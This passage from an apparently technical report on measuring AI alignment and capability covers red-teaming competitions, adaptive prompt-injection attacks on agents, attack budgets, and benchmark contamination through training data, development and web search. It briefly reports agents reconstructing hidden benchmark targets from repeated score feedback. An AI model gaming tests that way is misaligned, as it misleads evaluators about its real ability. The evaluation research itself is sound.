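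The organizers removed exact duplicates, but many near-duplicates remained. One participant produced 63 successful attacks using almost the same template in 21 scenarios. Counting them as 63 separate discoveries would greatly overstate the variety of the failures.

### Old attacks and attacks that adapt

A fixed set of old attacks is easy to rerun and tests every version of a system on the same prompts. It also shows whether an old failure has returned, and Kiela and colleagues recommend keeping earlier rounds for this reason. But a defense can look stronger on such a set than it does against someone who searches for its weaknesses.

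*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares the two approaches on AgentDojo. The agent ran on a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model from October 2024, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. Red teamers developed new attacks on a random subset of the office tasks, then tested them on held-out tasks. The strongest old attack succeeded in 11% of cases and the strongest new one in 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so they didn't depend on details of the office tasks.

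This result doesn't establish that the newer model's alignment gain vanished, because CAISI reports no equivalent search against the older model. Under such a search, the older model might have failed in 81% of cases or in nearly all of them. Measuring how much of the gain remains would require attacks adapted to each version.

An average over several attacks can also hide how well a defense works against an adaptive attacker. Kumar and colleagues found that their easy-to-hard training order lowered attack success by 16.5 percentage points compared with standard training, averaged over five attacks. One of the five used text optimized on a different model, while at least two adapted to the model under test.

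### Items chosen because one system failed

Suppose the tester searches for messages that make the improved assistant fail, keeps 100 of them and then gives the same messages to the old assistant. The improved assistant fails on all 100 because the tester selected them for that. If the old assistant fails on 60, the fix seems to have raised the failure rate by 40 percentage points, even if it prevents most false promises on ordinary messages. Choosing messages that make the old assistant fail biases the comparison in favor of the fix.

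Phang, Chen and colleagues measured this bias using 18 language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They used each model in turn to filter the easy items out of existing test sets, then tested all the models on what remained. Filtering with stronger models made the sets harder for nearly all the models. But a model dropped several places in the ranking when the filter used the same pretrained model, except for the weakest models, which were already at the bottom. The filters also kept more items on which human annotators disagreed. A search at the shop could likewise collect cases in which the policy is unclear and a promised refund isn't clearly false.

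The competition shows that the choice of target model can matter a great deal. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on all the models. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those found against Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. A tester who had looked for attacks only against Qwen could have wrongly concluded that Opus was immune.

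One remedy is to search for prompts that make each of several systems fail, keep equal numbers from each search, and score each system only on prompts found against the others. Without equal numbers, most prompts would come from weak systems, as they did in the competition's set. The method still depends on the choice of systems and works poorly if they all share a weakness.

If the developers used one auditor model to find and fix failures, the tester should use a held-out generator: a different model with different instructions, neither of which the developers have seen. The fix may work only on the kinds of message that the first auditor tends to write. The results from Slater and colleagues are a reason to use more than one held-out generator.

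The fairest way to measure an alignment gain is to run a new search against each version. Both searches need the same generator, instructions, oracle, scenarios and number of attempts. The tester then compares how easily each search found failures, rather than how the versions score on prompts that made one of them fail.

### How the budget changes the result

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

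1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails on 2% of attempts, 50 attempts will produce at least one failure about 64% of the time. The table compares this system with a version without the fix, which fails on 10% of attempts.

| Attempts per scenario | Failure found without the fix | Failure found with the fix | Alignment gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 2.0% | 8.0 points |
| 10 | 65.1% | 18.3% | 46.8 points |
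| 50 | 99.5% | 63.6% | 35.9 points |
| 200 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 1.8 points |

The fix raises the average number of attempts needed to find a first failure from 10 to 50, but it looks very effective in a test of 10 attempts and almost useless in a test of 200. Testers should therefore report this average along with results at several attempt limits.

A search that finds no failures needs the same care. If 300 independent attempts find none, the chance that any one attempt makes the system fail could still be as high as 1%.

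Real attempts aren't independent. Some scenarios are much harder to break than others, and a generator may keep producing variations of one idea that doesn't work. If the system has a 4% chance of failing per attempt in half the scenarios and can't fail in the other half, the average is still 2%, but 50 attempts per scenario find a failure in only 44% of scenarios. Learning can have the opposite effect, because a searcher who finds a weakness will succeed more often afterward.

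CAISI repeated attacks for five malicious tasks 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, the rate would have risen to almost 100%, so some attacks must have had a much lower chance than the average.

The competition shows a similar gap. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scored scenarios. If the attempts had been evenly divided and independent, a success rate of 0.5% would have broken about 30 scenarios, but participants broke 13. The scenarios differed in difficulty, effort was uneven, and people could reuse an attack that had already worked.

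### What a discovered failure can establish

A verified failure proves that the system can behave badly within the stated limits. The search also gives a rough estimate of the effort someone with similar skill and information would need to find such a failure. In the competition, attackers could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. The rates are probably too high for a less informed attacker, but a more skilled one might exceed them.

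None of this measures how often ordinary users encounter the failure. Even the frequencies from Bloom apply only to the scenarios it generates, and Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that evaluations like Petri are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

A failure can matter even if users would rarely trigger it by accident. Suppose only one customer in 100,000 would by chance use the wording that makes the assistant promise a late refund. With 10,000 conversations a year, the shop might expect to see this once a decade. But if someone finds the wording and posts it on a bargain-hunting forum, hundreds of customers could use it the same week.

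## Leaked test items in training, development and web search

Testers often publish their test items so that others can reuse them, and published items can leak. Suppose the shop's tester posts the kettle question online with its correct answer. The page may end up in the next model's training data. A developer may copy the question into the prompt as a worked example (a few-shot example), or a prompt optimizer may score candidate prompts on it. If the assistant can search the web, it may find the page during the test.

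| Route | What it can inflate | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The score of every pipeline built on the model | Write new items that match the old ones, or try to make the model recite the old ones |
| Development data | The apparent benefit of a prompt, fix or version | Keep a sealed test set and a log of who or what used each item |
| Search during the test | The apparent ability to reason or find information | Read the search logs, then block or replace the source |

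Leaks through training, development and web search affect the measured alignment gain differently. If a test item was in the model's training data, the assistant has seen it both with and without the fix. The measured rate of false promises may then be too low for both versions, which can make the gain look smaller. An item that leaks while developers work on the fix helps only the version with the fix, so the tester will count all of that help as alignment gain. Leakage through search helps both versions unless the fix changes how the assistant searches.

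### New problems that match the old ones

The best-known check on training data dates from 2024. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote a private counterpart to GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems. They built the new set, GSM1k, in three steps:

1. Annotators read three GSM8k problems and wrote a new one that needed the same number of steps, without help from a language model.
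2. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. Of the 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this stage, and 1,375 also passed a final quality audit.
3. The researchers discarded problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, because models find bigger numbers harder. This left 1,205 problems.

They then checked that the two sets were equally difficult. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems or 4.07 old ones. Two models with no exposure to GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets, but they were weak and solved too few problems for this to be much of a check.

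Accuracy was up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them, while the leading models of the time, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Even the affected models hadn't simply memorized answers; Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

The developers of the leading models may have filtered their data more carefully, or those models may have been good enough at arithmetic that exposure no longer mattered. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company filtered only that model's data.

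To look for memorization more directly, they measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8k test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Exposure also doesn't always raise scores. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that leaked items raised accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, but had little effect on MMLU.

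The effect of leaked test items may also depend on what the model does in the pipeline. In *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), models either answered tax-law questions directly or translated them into Prolog, a logic programming language, for a program to solve. Answering directly, Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.9% with an estimated contamination of about 90%, and GPT-4.1 scored 85.7% with about 30%. With Prolog, Gemini scored 86.8%, close to the 83.8% of Claude Sonnet 4, which had low contamination. These comparisons involve different models, so they don't establish that translation removed the benefit of having seen the test items.

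### Recited fixes and faulty tests

Writing a matched set takes a lot of work when every item is a real software problem. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 such problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an easier way to check it for leaks, by trying to make models recite the items.

For each problem, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns. GPT-5 had the problem description and the original fix, and could change its approach after each reply. One judge model rated how much specific information a reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its questions. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. In one example, Gemini received only a problem's ID and reproduced details of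 both the description and the fix.

The audit shows that these models had seen some of the problems. But OpenAI didn't publish how many problems each model could reproduce, so the effect on scores is unknown. The audit also can't rule out contamination in a model, because a model may benefit from text it has seen but can't reproduce.

The audit also examined the tests that decide whether a fix is correct. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required one specific implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for behavior that the description didn't mention. The 138 problems aren't a random sample, since models are more likely to fail on flawed problems. If the other 362 problems had no serious flaws, about 16% of the full set would be flawed.

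Leakage can help a model more when the tests are faulty. One problem's tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions. A correct fix that used another name would fail, while a model that remembered the original fix would pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that it associated with a later release of the software. This is a borderline case of contamination, because an experienced programmer might also know the release notes.

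OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI, an outside evaluator, labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same check found fewer and milder cases of recitation. But OpenAI later reported that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so it may not remain useful for long. The increase alone doesn't show how much came from better models and how much from exposure to the problems.

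### Why a score can fall on rewritten items

Testers who can't afford new items often rewrite public ones. Suppose the shop's assistant replies correctly to 95 of 100 published messages but only 85 of the rewritten versions. The assistant may have memorized the published messages, or the rewritten ones may be harder, perhaps because they are longer. Some rewritten messages may also be faulty, like the kettle that "has never opened", and the oracle may have marked sensible replies to them wrong.

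The tester first has people read the rewritten messages, without seeing any replies, to separate these explanations. Suppose they find three faulty messages, all among the extra failures. The tester then gives both versions of the remaining messages to a model released before the originals were published. If that model does 4 points worse on the rewritten versions, greater difficulty probably explains about four more of the ten extra failures. Memorization could explain the other three.

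This estimate is rough because the older model may find the same rewrite harder than a newer one would, and three failures in 100 could easily be due to chance. The same three explanations could account for the small drops that Mahmud and colleagues measured on rewritten SWE-bench code, though their tests make faulty rewrites less likely.

### Items that leak during development

In the GSM1k study, Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops in accuracy but did not assign especially high probability to the GSM8k text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its reward model, which scored reasoning steps during training, leaked information about the solutions. They also suggest that some developers collected training data similar to the benchmark, or used benchmark scores to choose which version of a model to release. Several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard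 did much worse on the new problems.

Test results can exaggerate a gain when developers choose the best of many prompts, or a weakness when they look for the worst of many wordings. Suppose developers try 20 prompts that each cause false promises in 5% of cases, and keep the one with the lowest measured rate on a 400-message test set. If the chance errors are independent, that rate will be about 3% on average, so the developers would report an improvement of 2 percentage points when nothing had improved. A prompt optimizer that uses the test set for feedback can overfit in the same way, and it tries many more prompts.

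The tester can search the prompt, the few-shot examples and the optimizer's data for long strings that also appear in the test. This finds copied items but not a rule that an engineer wrote after reading a test item, so the team also needs a log of every person and program that read an item or received a score. The final comparison should use a sealed set that the developers score only once.

Testing a model through an API can expose the test items, because the company that runs the model receives every question. Zhang and colleagues therefore held back a few finished GSM1k problems. If a model later did better on the problems they had sent than on the ones they had held back, that would be evidence of a leak.

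An agent may also learn the answers without access to the answer file if it can resubmit its work many times and see its score each time. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark project in which agents reconstructed hidden targets from feedback.

### Answers found on the web

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* measured the third route on six medical benchmarks. The main experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent with complete search logs. The researchers looked for three kinds of leak:

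- **Metadata:** the search results include a site that hosts benchmarks or exam questions. A program finds these by matching web addresses.
- **Question context:** a page contains the wording of the question but not the answer. A program finds the longest string that the page and the question share.
- **Explicit answer:** a page contains both. A language model reads the page and decides.

In a comparison with human labels on one benchmark, the answer detector found 83.3% of the leaks and raised no false alarms.

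The agent found explicit answers to about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, but to only 1% of those in the newer MedXpertQA. On MedMCQA, 19% of the agent's provisional answers were correct just before it opened a page with the answer, and 79% were correct just afterward. Finding the site that hosted a benchmark, without finding the answer, didn't consistently help.

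The study reports that leakage inflates scores by up to 4%. This figure appears to come from a set of 149 biology and chemistry questions. The agent scored 24.8% on the full set and 20.8% on the questions without a metadata leak. But it found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points. The rest of the gap may come from other differences between the questions with and without a metadata leak. On MedMCQA, leaving out the questions with explicit answers lowers the score from about 87% to 85%, though these questions may also differ in difficulty from the rest.

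A high leakage rate doesn't necessarily inflate scores by much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. Valyu, an agent that seems to search curated sources, had no leaks on those questions but a 78% leakage rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from medical abstracts in the PubMed database. Restricting an agent to trusted sites doesn't prevent leaks when the test comes from those sites.

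For long answers such as programs, an automatic check can be simpler. *Agent2World* (2025) searched an agent's retrieved text for any ten-token string from the correct solution, and found no matches in 32 tasks from one benchmark and 18 from another. This check would miss a reworded solution, and it can't work when the answer is a single letter.

### Memory mistaken for search

An agent can also do well on a search test by using what its model learned in training instead of searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined this on BrowseComp, a public set of questions that require long web searches. Without tools, the model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts. These answers may come from general knowledge, so they don't prove that the questions leaked.

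The researchers then gave six models a search tool for a fixed document library, after removing every document that supported the correct answer. The average score was 26.1% without tools and 6.2% with this blocked search. In the search logs, more than half of the agents' queries contained key information that came from the model's own reasoning instead of an earlier search result. The researchers conclude that the agents mostly used search to confirm guesses.

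The blocked test supports a weaker conclusion, because an agent that finds no evidence may be right not to guess. If the returns policy disappears from the shop's search index, the assistant should send the customer to an employee instead of answering from memory, even if its memory is correct. A test that counts only correct answers would penalize this referral. Testers who block a source should count wrong answers and refusals to guess separately.

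To make memory less useful, the researchers wrote 335 new questions. Each needs at least one fact published in the previous 90 days, taken from sources such as news, sports and software-vulnerability databases. They excluded widely reported events, and reviewers discarded any question that older pages could answer. Without tools, every model scored below 2%.

With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2% on the new questions, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Their scores dropped by 13.8 to 35.8 points, with an average of about 29. People solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they attempted and 31% of the new ones, which suggests that the new questions aren't harder for someone who has to search. However, part of the drop could be due to the particular search service and page reader the agents used, which may make recent, obscure pages harder to reach.

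### Tracing a correct answer to its source

A search log can show that an agent opened a page with the answer, but not whether the agent needed it. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, tested this by changing the sources. They gave three open models the same 135 questions under three conditions: the normal sources, those sources plus a sentence stating the correct answer, and those sources plus a sentence stating a wrong answer. They ran each question through four interfaces, including a search tool and a memory store.

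| Correct answers | Normal sources | Correct answer added | Wrong answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

The wrong-answer condition controls for the effect of adding any extra text. If the added text had helped merely by drawing attention to the right document, scores would have risen in this condition too. Luo and Peng emphasize the difference between the last two columns, 19.1 to 25.9 points, as evidence that success depended on the supplied answer. That difference includes the harm done by the wrong answer, so the inflation from a leak is instead the difference between the first two columns, 11.3 to 18.0 points.

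A leak can also distort a comparison between systems. The larger Qwen model led the smaller one by 5.0 points with normal sources, but this lead disappeared when the correct answer was available.

In a second experiment, the answer was split between two sources. For example, one stated that a film was dedicated to a person identified only by a code, and the other gave the name behind the code. The two models tested still did 11.8 and 14.6 points better with the correct name than with a wrong one. But a detector that looked for a single source containing words from both the question and the answer stopped working, and its AUC fell from above 0.9 in the first experiment to 0.38 and 0.14. A tester who searches the logs for one suspicious page would miss this kind of leak.

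The experiment used small, older models, and Luo and Peng planted the answers themselves, so it doesn't show how often agents find leaked answers. The design is still easy to reuse. The shop's tester could add a page to the search index with the kettle question and the answer "refuse the refund", then replace it with a page that has the answer "approve the refund". If the assistant's reply changes with the page, the assistant is copying the page instead of applying the policy.

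### Publishing tests that models can't learn from

Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, argue that leakage is inevitable once a test is public in readable form. The usual defenses have drawbacks. Outsiders can't easily verify results on a private test, frequent replacement makes scores hard to compare over time, and rewording can change an item's difficulty. They propose publishing items in a form that a model can answer but can't learn from.

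When most language models read a question, they store intermediate values for each token in a key-value cache. They can write an answer from this cache without reading the question again, but ordinary training requires the question's text. Under this proposal, a benchmark's creators would run each question through a chosen "anchor" model and publish the cache, one additional set of internal values and the correct answer, but not the question. To test a different model, evaluators would convert the cache with a mathematical mapping between the two models.

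This would prevent a web crawler from accidentally adding readable questions to a training set. But it has substantial costs:

- Readers can't inspect the questions, so a flaw like the missing function name in SWE-bench Verified would be much harder to find.
- Researchers have recovered text from such caches, although the attack works less well on many newer model designs. Someone who can run the anchor model might also simply ask it to repeat the question.
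- A cache for 100,000 tokens can take up 50 GB. Al-Lawati and colleagues estimate that compression could reduce this to 350 MB.
- Errors in the conversion could change a model's score. The conversion also needs access to the model's internals, which companies with closed models rarely give to outsiders.
- The method suits single questions better than conversations or agent tasks.

The last point rules it out for the shop's assistant as a whole, because the search program and the safety check both need readable text. The paper supports its proposal with earlier results on the parts but does not test a complete benchmark. A private set with a planned release date is more practical for a pipeline. Zhang and colleagues chose this for GSM1k and promised to publish the set by June 2025.

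### What leakage could mean for alignment tests

All these leakage studies measured task success. A model could plausibly learn to refuse well-known harmful prompts, such as those in AdvBench, without becoming safer on others, but none of the studies tested this.

Leakage may also work differently in an alignment test. A leaked arithmetic answer helps with one problem, but refusal is an acceptable reply to every harmful prompt in a set, so a model might learn to recognize the set's typical wording without memorizing any item. Leakage could also make the model more likely to comply if the training data contains web pages where harmful prompts are followed by harmful answers.

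Two earlier results don't settle the question. CAISI's new attacks succeeded against a Claude model far more often than old ones did. The model may have learned to resist known attacks, but the new attacks were also designed to exploit its weaknesses. Kumar and colleagues found large safety gains on benchmarks whose prompts differed clearly from their fine-tuning data, so those gains probably didn't depend on copied prompts. But they didn't compare the benchmarks with the models' original training data, which could have included them.

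A matched set like GSM1k would be a good first test. The tester writes new harmful prompts that match the published ones in subject, severity and style, then gives both sets to versions of the model with and without safety training. Suppose these are the rates of harmful answers:

| | Published prompts | New matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **Without safety training** | 80% | 80% |
| **With safety training** | 2% | 26% |
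| **Alignment gain** | 78 points | 54 points |

Retention is 69%. The version without safety training does equally badly on both sets, so the new prompts aren't harder in general. The 24-point drop could come from exposure or from a difference in style that the tester failed to match.

A developer who controls training can separate these explanations with a randomized experiment. They write one set of prompts, add a random half to the safety training with suitable refusals, and test the model on both halves. Because chance decides which prompts the model has seen, exposure is the reason if it refuses the seen half more often.

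Testers already use harmless near-copies of the published prompts to balance a set, and these can also reveal this kind of recognition. For the shop, a near-copy could add a sentence to the kettle question stating that the box was delivered only last week and that the returns policy counts from delivery. An assistant that still refuses the refund may have learned to recognize the question without learning to apply the policy.

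## Tests divided by date and renewed on a schedule

Writing matched new items by hand takes a lot of work, and a private set is useful only while it stays private. A temporal split is another way to get unseen items. It compares a system's scores on items from before and after a date such as the model's training cutoff.

A temporal split is a natural experiment in which an item's date, rather than random assignment, determines whether the model could have seen it in training. But older and newer items may also differ in difficulty, topic or source, so a lower score on the newer ones doesn't prove that the older ones leaked.

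### The dates in a pipeline

A pipeline has several dates besides its model's training cutoff. Suppose the shop's change from a 30-day returns window to a 14-day one takes effect on 1 January 2026. If a customer buys a toaster on 5 January and asks for a refund on 25 January, the correct answer is no, because 20 days have passed.

| Date | In the shop's pipeline | How it can cause a false promise |
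|---|---|---|
| Model's training cutoff | June 2025 | The model learned the 30-day window from the shop's website |
| Last edit to the prompt | November 2025 | The prompt says "30 days" |
| Last edit to the safety check | November 2025 | The check accepts any refund within 30 days |
| Last update of the search index | 20 December 2025 | The search program retrieves the old policy |

The tester should record all these dates and split the items at the one that matters for the effect being measured. For the policy change, that date is 1 January. A split at the model's cutoff would group the toaster question with questions from August, when 30 days was still correct.

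The oracle also depends on dates. If the customer had bought the toaster on 28 December, the shop would have to decide which window applied, and the tester would have to write that rule into the oracle.

Leakage usually raises a score, while outdated information lowers it because the answer is no longer right. Suppose a test published last year contains the day-20 question with the answer "yes". A model that memorized this answer will now fail, as it should, unless the oracle is also out of date.

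### Programming problems sorted by month

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) has the best-known temporal split. It collects 511 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, almost all on the websites LeetCode and AtCoder. It labels each problem with its contest date and plots models' scores by month. Each model wrote ten programs per problem, and its score was the share of programs that passed every test.

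DeepSeek's 33B base model scored about 60% on LeetCode problems from May 2023 but close to 0% on those from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff is November 2023, also scored lower on LeetCode problems published from that month on.

Exposure is the most likely reason for DeepSeek's fall on the LeetCode problems. Other models' results make it unlikely that the problems just became harder. The tested version of GPT-4 Turbo had a cutoff of April 2023, before the earliest problem in the set, and its scores did not change drastically over the months. A sudden rise in difficulty should have lowered them too.

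On AtCoder, however, scores stayed fairly stable for all models, including DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's training data may have included LeetCode problems but few from AtCoder. A tester who used only AtCoder would have missed the contamination, so stable scores across the cutoff are weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

Smaller drops are hard to interpret because each month contains few problems. LeetCode supplied about 18 a month, so a monthly score near 50% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Codestral scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones, and Jain and colleagues count it among the models with likely contamination. Even if those scores cover all 511 problems, the 95% margin of error on the 8.2-point drop is 8 to 9 points.

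A change in the mix of sources can also look like leakage. Suppose a model always solves 50% of LeetCode problems and 30% of AtCoder problems. If LeetCode's share of the test falls from 70% to 30%, the overall score will fall from 44% to 36%. Testers should therefore plot each source separately, as Jain and colleagues did.

The stated cutoff may be wrong. A company may report when its main training data ends but fine-tune the model on later text. The model would then have seen some items dated after the cutoff, which would make the drop look smaller. When a company publishes no cutoff, Jain and colleagues use the release date, which is safer but leaves fewer items to test on. The release date also doesn't protect against exposure if the company later updates the model under the same name.

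### Recent software problems for agents

Two studies from 2025 applied the same idea to agents that fix bugs in real software. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) introduced SWE-bench-Live, a set of 1,319 tasks from 93 Python repositories, with bug reports dating from January 2024 to April 2025. To make old code run, they limited the installer to package versions that existed at the time, so each task's environment matches its date.

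Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands scaffold solved 19.25% of these tasks, compared with 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified, the older public set, under the same settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents may be overfitted to the older benchmark.

The dates don't support a simple leakage explanation. The tested version of Claude is from February 2025, so nearly nine in ten of the "live" tasks are older than the model. Its success rate also showed no clear trend across quarters. Difficulty probably explains part of the gap. People screened SWE-bench Verified for clear descriptions and fair tests, but a program assembled SWE-bench-Live. The agent's success rate also fell as fixes grew, from 48% when the correct fix changed fewer than five lines in one file to under 10% when it involved three or more files.

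Zhang and colleagues also found that the agent solved 22.96% of the 216 tasks from repositories used in the original SWE-bench and 18.89% of the tasks from other repositories. They see this as further evidence of overfitting, but the difference is 4 ± 6 points, so it could be due to chance.

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) compared tasks from January 2025 with tasks from March and April. It ran each model five times in one simple scaffold and marked results that included bug reports older than the model's release. The benchmark has 294 tasks from 169 repositories.

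| Model | January | March–April |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 19.1% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.2% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.2% | 9.3% |

Of the 13 configurations tested, only GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on the later tasks. This is weak evidence of leakage, because most of the later tasks also predate the tested version, which is dated 14 April 2025. The published percentages are consistent with 117 tasks in January and 105 in March–April, so the choice of tasks alone could cause a 4-point difference. The reported standard errors of about 1 point cover only variation between runs.

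Newer models have replaced all of these, but the method has spread. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) lists several other automatically collected sets, including SWE-Bench++, which has 11,133 tasks from 3,971 repositories.

### How to renew a test

A set of recent items doesn't stay recent, so some testers replace the items on a schedule. The process has six steps.

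1. **Collect** dated material. Badertdinov and colleagues began with about 450,000 proposed code changes linked to bug reports.
2. **Filter** out unsuitable items. They required, for example, that a change had been accepted and included tests, which left about 153,400.
3. **Write the oracle.** For software, the project's own tests can serve as one.
4. **Check** each item. At least one test must fail before the correct fix and pass after it. Only 21,336 tasks survived installation and testing. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the tests and dropped tasks with inconsistent results.
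5. **Release** the items with their dates and a version number.
6. **Retire** items that are old, exposed or too easy.

Passing tests don't show that a bug report is clear enough to act on, so people still need to read a sample of the reports. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to predict human judgments of clarity, but it was right only 79% of the time, while always choosing the most common label in the validation data would have been right 80% of the time.

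*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) shows how the last two steps can work. The test covers mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and instruction following. The plan is to replace about one sixth of the questions each month, so the whole test turns over in about six months. New questions stay private for a month. Many tasks are easy to refill with new questions. For example, one task is to correct typos that a program has added to the abstract of a recent scientific paper.

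White and colleagues replace the oldest and easiest tasks first. This keeps the test useful for strong models but also makes it harder over time, so a lower score on a newer edition doesn't mean a model has become worse.

*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much room for improvement a test has left, to help decide when to retire the whole test. The estimate combines current scores, weighted toward stronger models, with a 30-day projection. On a scale where 1 means that models score zero, Humanity's Last Exam had 0.63 left by April 2026, while AIME 2025, a mathematics competition only a year old, had 0.12.

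### Daily questions from the news

*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates renewal completely. A program collects the past day's news, and GPT-4.1 writes multiple-choice questions from the articles. In a separate step, the model rejects questions that are ambiguous or that refer to "the article". One day's set of 2,350 questions cost $4.21 to write and check. Each set gets a signature that records the model, its settings, the date and a random code, so others can refer to exactly the same questions.

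Human reviewers judged 92% of a sample to be clear, and every answer they checked matched its source article. But recent articles can contain old facts. Reviewers rejected a question about when the boxer George Foreman was born, for example, because a model could know the answer from earlier text. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model given no articles answered 54.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of those correct answers probably came from background knowledge of continuing stories. Testers should run each new set without retrieval to see how much the model can already answer.

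Most models above about 4 billion parameters scored around 95% when given the right article, so much of the remaining difficulty was in finding it. Li and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the top article from each of three search methods. When the search covered ten days of news instead of one, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 88.3% with the best method and from 66.3% to 57.5% with the worst. A search index can therefore cause errors by keeping old documents as well as by missing new ones.

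### Answers stored as code

Some questions stay the same while their answers change. "Can I return order K-3107?" may have the answer yes on Monday and no on Tuesday. Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Based Agentic Evaluation for Real-Time Data Science Tasks*, propose storing the answer as a program that the tester runs at the same time as the system under test. For the shop, it could look like this:

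```
def refund_allowed(order_id, asked_on):
    bought_on = database.purchase_date(order_id)
    window = policies.in_force(bought_on).return_days
    return (asked_on - bought_on).days <= window
```

This version applies the policy in force on the day of purchase. For the toaster bought on 5 January, it compares 20 days with a 14-day window and returns "no". For one bought on 28 December, it compares 28 days with the old 30-day window and returns "yes".

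The function should read the purchase date straight from the database. If it used the assistant's order tool and that tool returned the delivery date by mistake, the function and the assistant could produce the same wrong answer.

Tamhane and colleagues at Adobe tested the idea on an agent that finds datasets for machine-learning tasks. A language model split the agent's response and the reference answer into individual claims, matched them and gave a pass or fail verdict. Its agreement with experts was 0.427 when the reference was code and 0.331 when it was written instructions, on a scale where 0 is chance. The researchers describe this as a 29% improvement, but the published precision and recall correspond to 34 correct verdicts out of 53 with code and 33 with instructions, a difference of one verdict.

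The study also used synthetic data, and the function in its worked example retrieved a stored specification instead of calculating an answer from live data. It therefore doesn't test whether the answers stay correct as data changes, which is the method's main appeal. The method still makes sense for questions a program can answer. For the shop, a program can determine whether a refund is due, but a person or a model has to judge whether the reply promised one.

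### Linking one edition to the next

Suppose a system succeeds on 80% of the spring edition of a test and 72% of the summer edition. The tester also runs a frozen reference, a system that hasn't changed since spring, and its success rate falls from 70% to 64%. The system's own change is then

(72 − 80) − (64 − 70) = −8 + 6 = −2 points.

The reference's fall suggests that the new items are about 6 points harder. The other 2 points of the system's fall may be due to the system itself, perhaps because some of the spring items had leaked into its training data. But with 400 independent items per edition, the result is −2 ± 9 points, so it could easily be chance. Using more items and several references makes the estimate more reliable.

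The tester should freeze the reference's model, prompts and scaffold but give it the same current documents as the system under test. If the reference kept searching an index from before January, its score would also fall because the returns policy in that index was out of date.

Even then, the reference may not respond to harder items in the same way. A system that solves 3% of the spring items can't fall by 6 points. An old model may also lose points because it knows less about recent events, which would exaggerate the difficulty of the new items. In the SWE-rebench results, GPT-4.1 fell by 4.4 points between the two periods, while the four models released before March 2025 improved by 0.5 to 3.0 points. GPT-4.1 lost about 6 points relative to them, but the best of the four solved only about a fifth of the tasks, so they are an uncertain guide to how a stronger model should have done.

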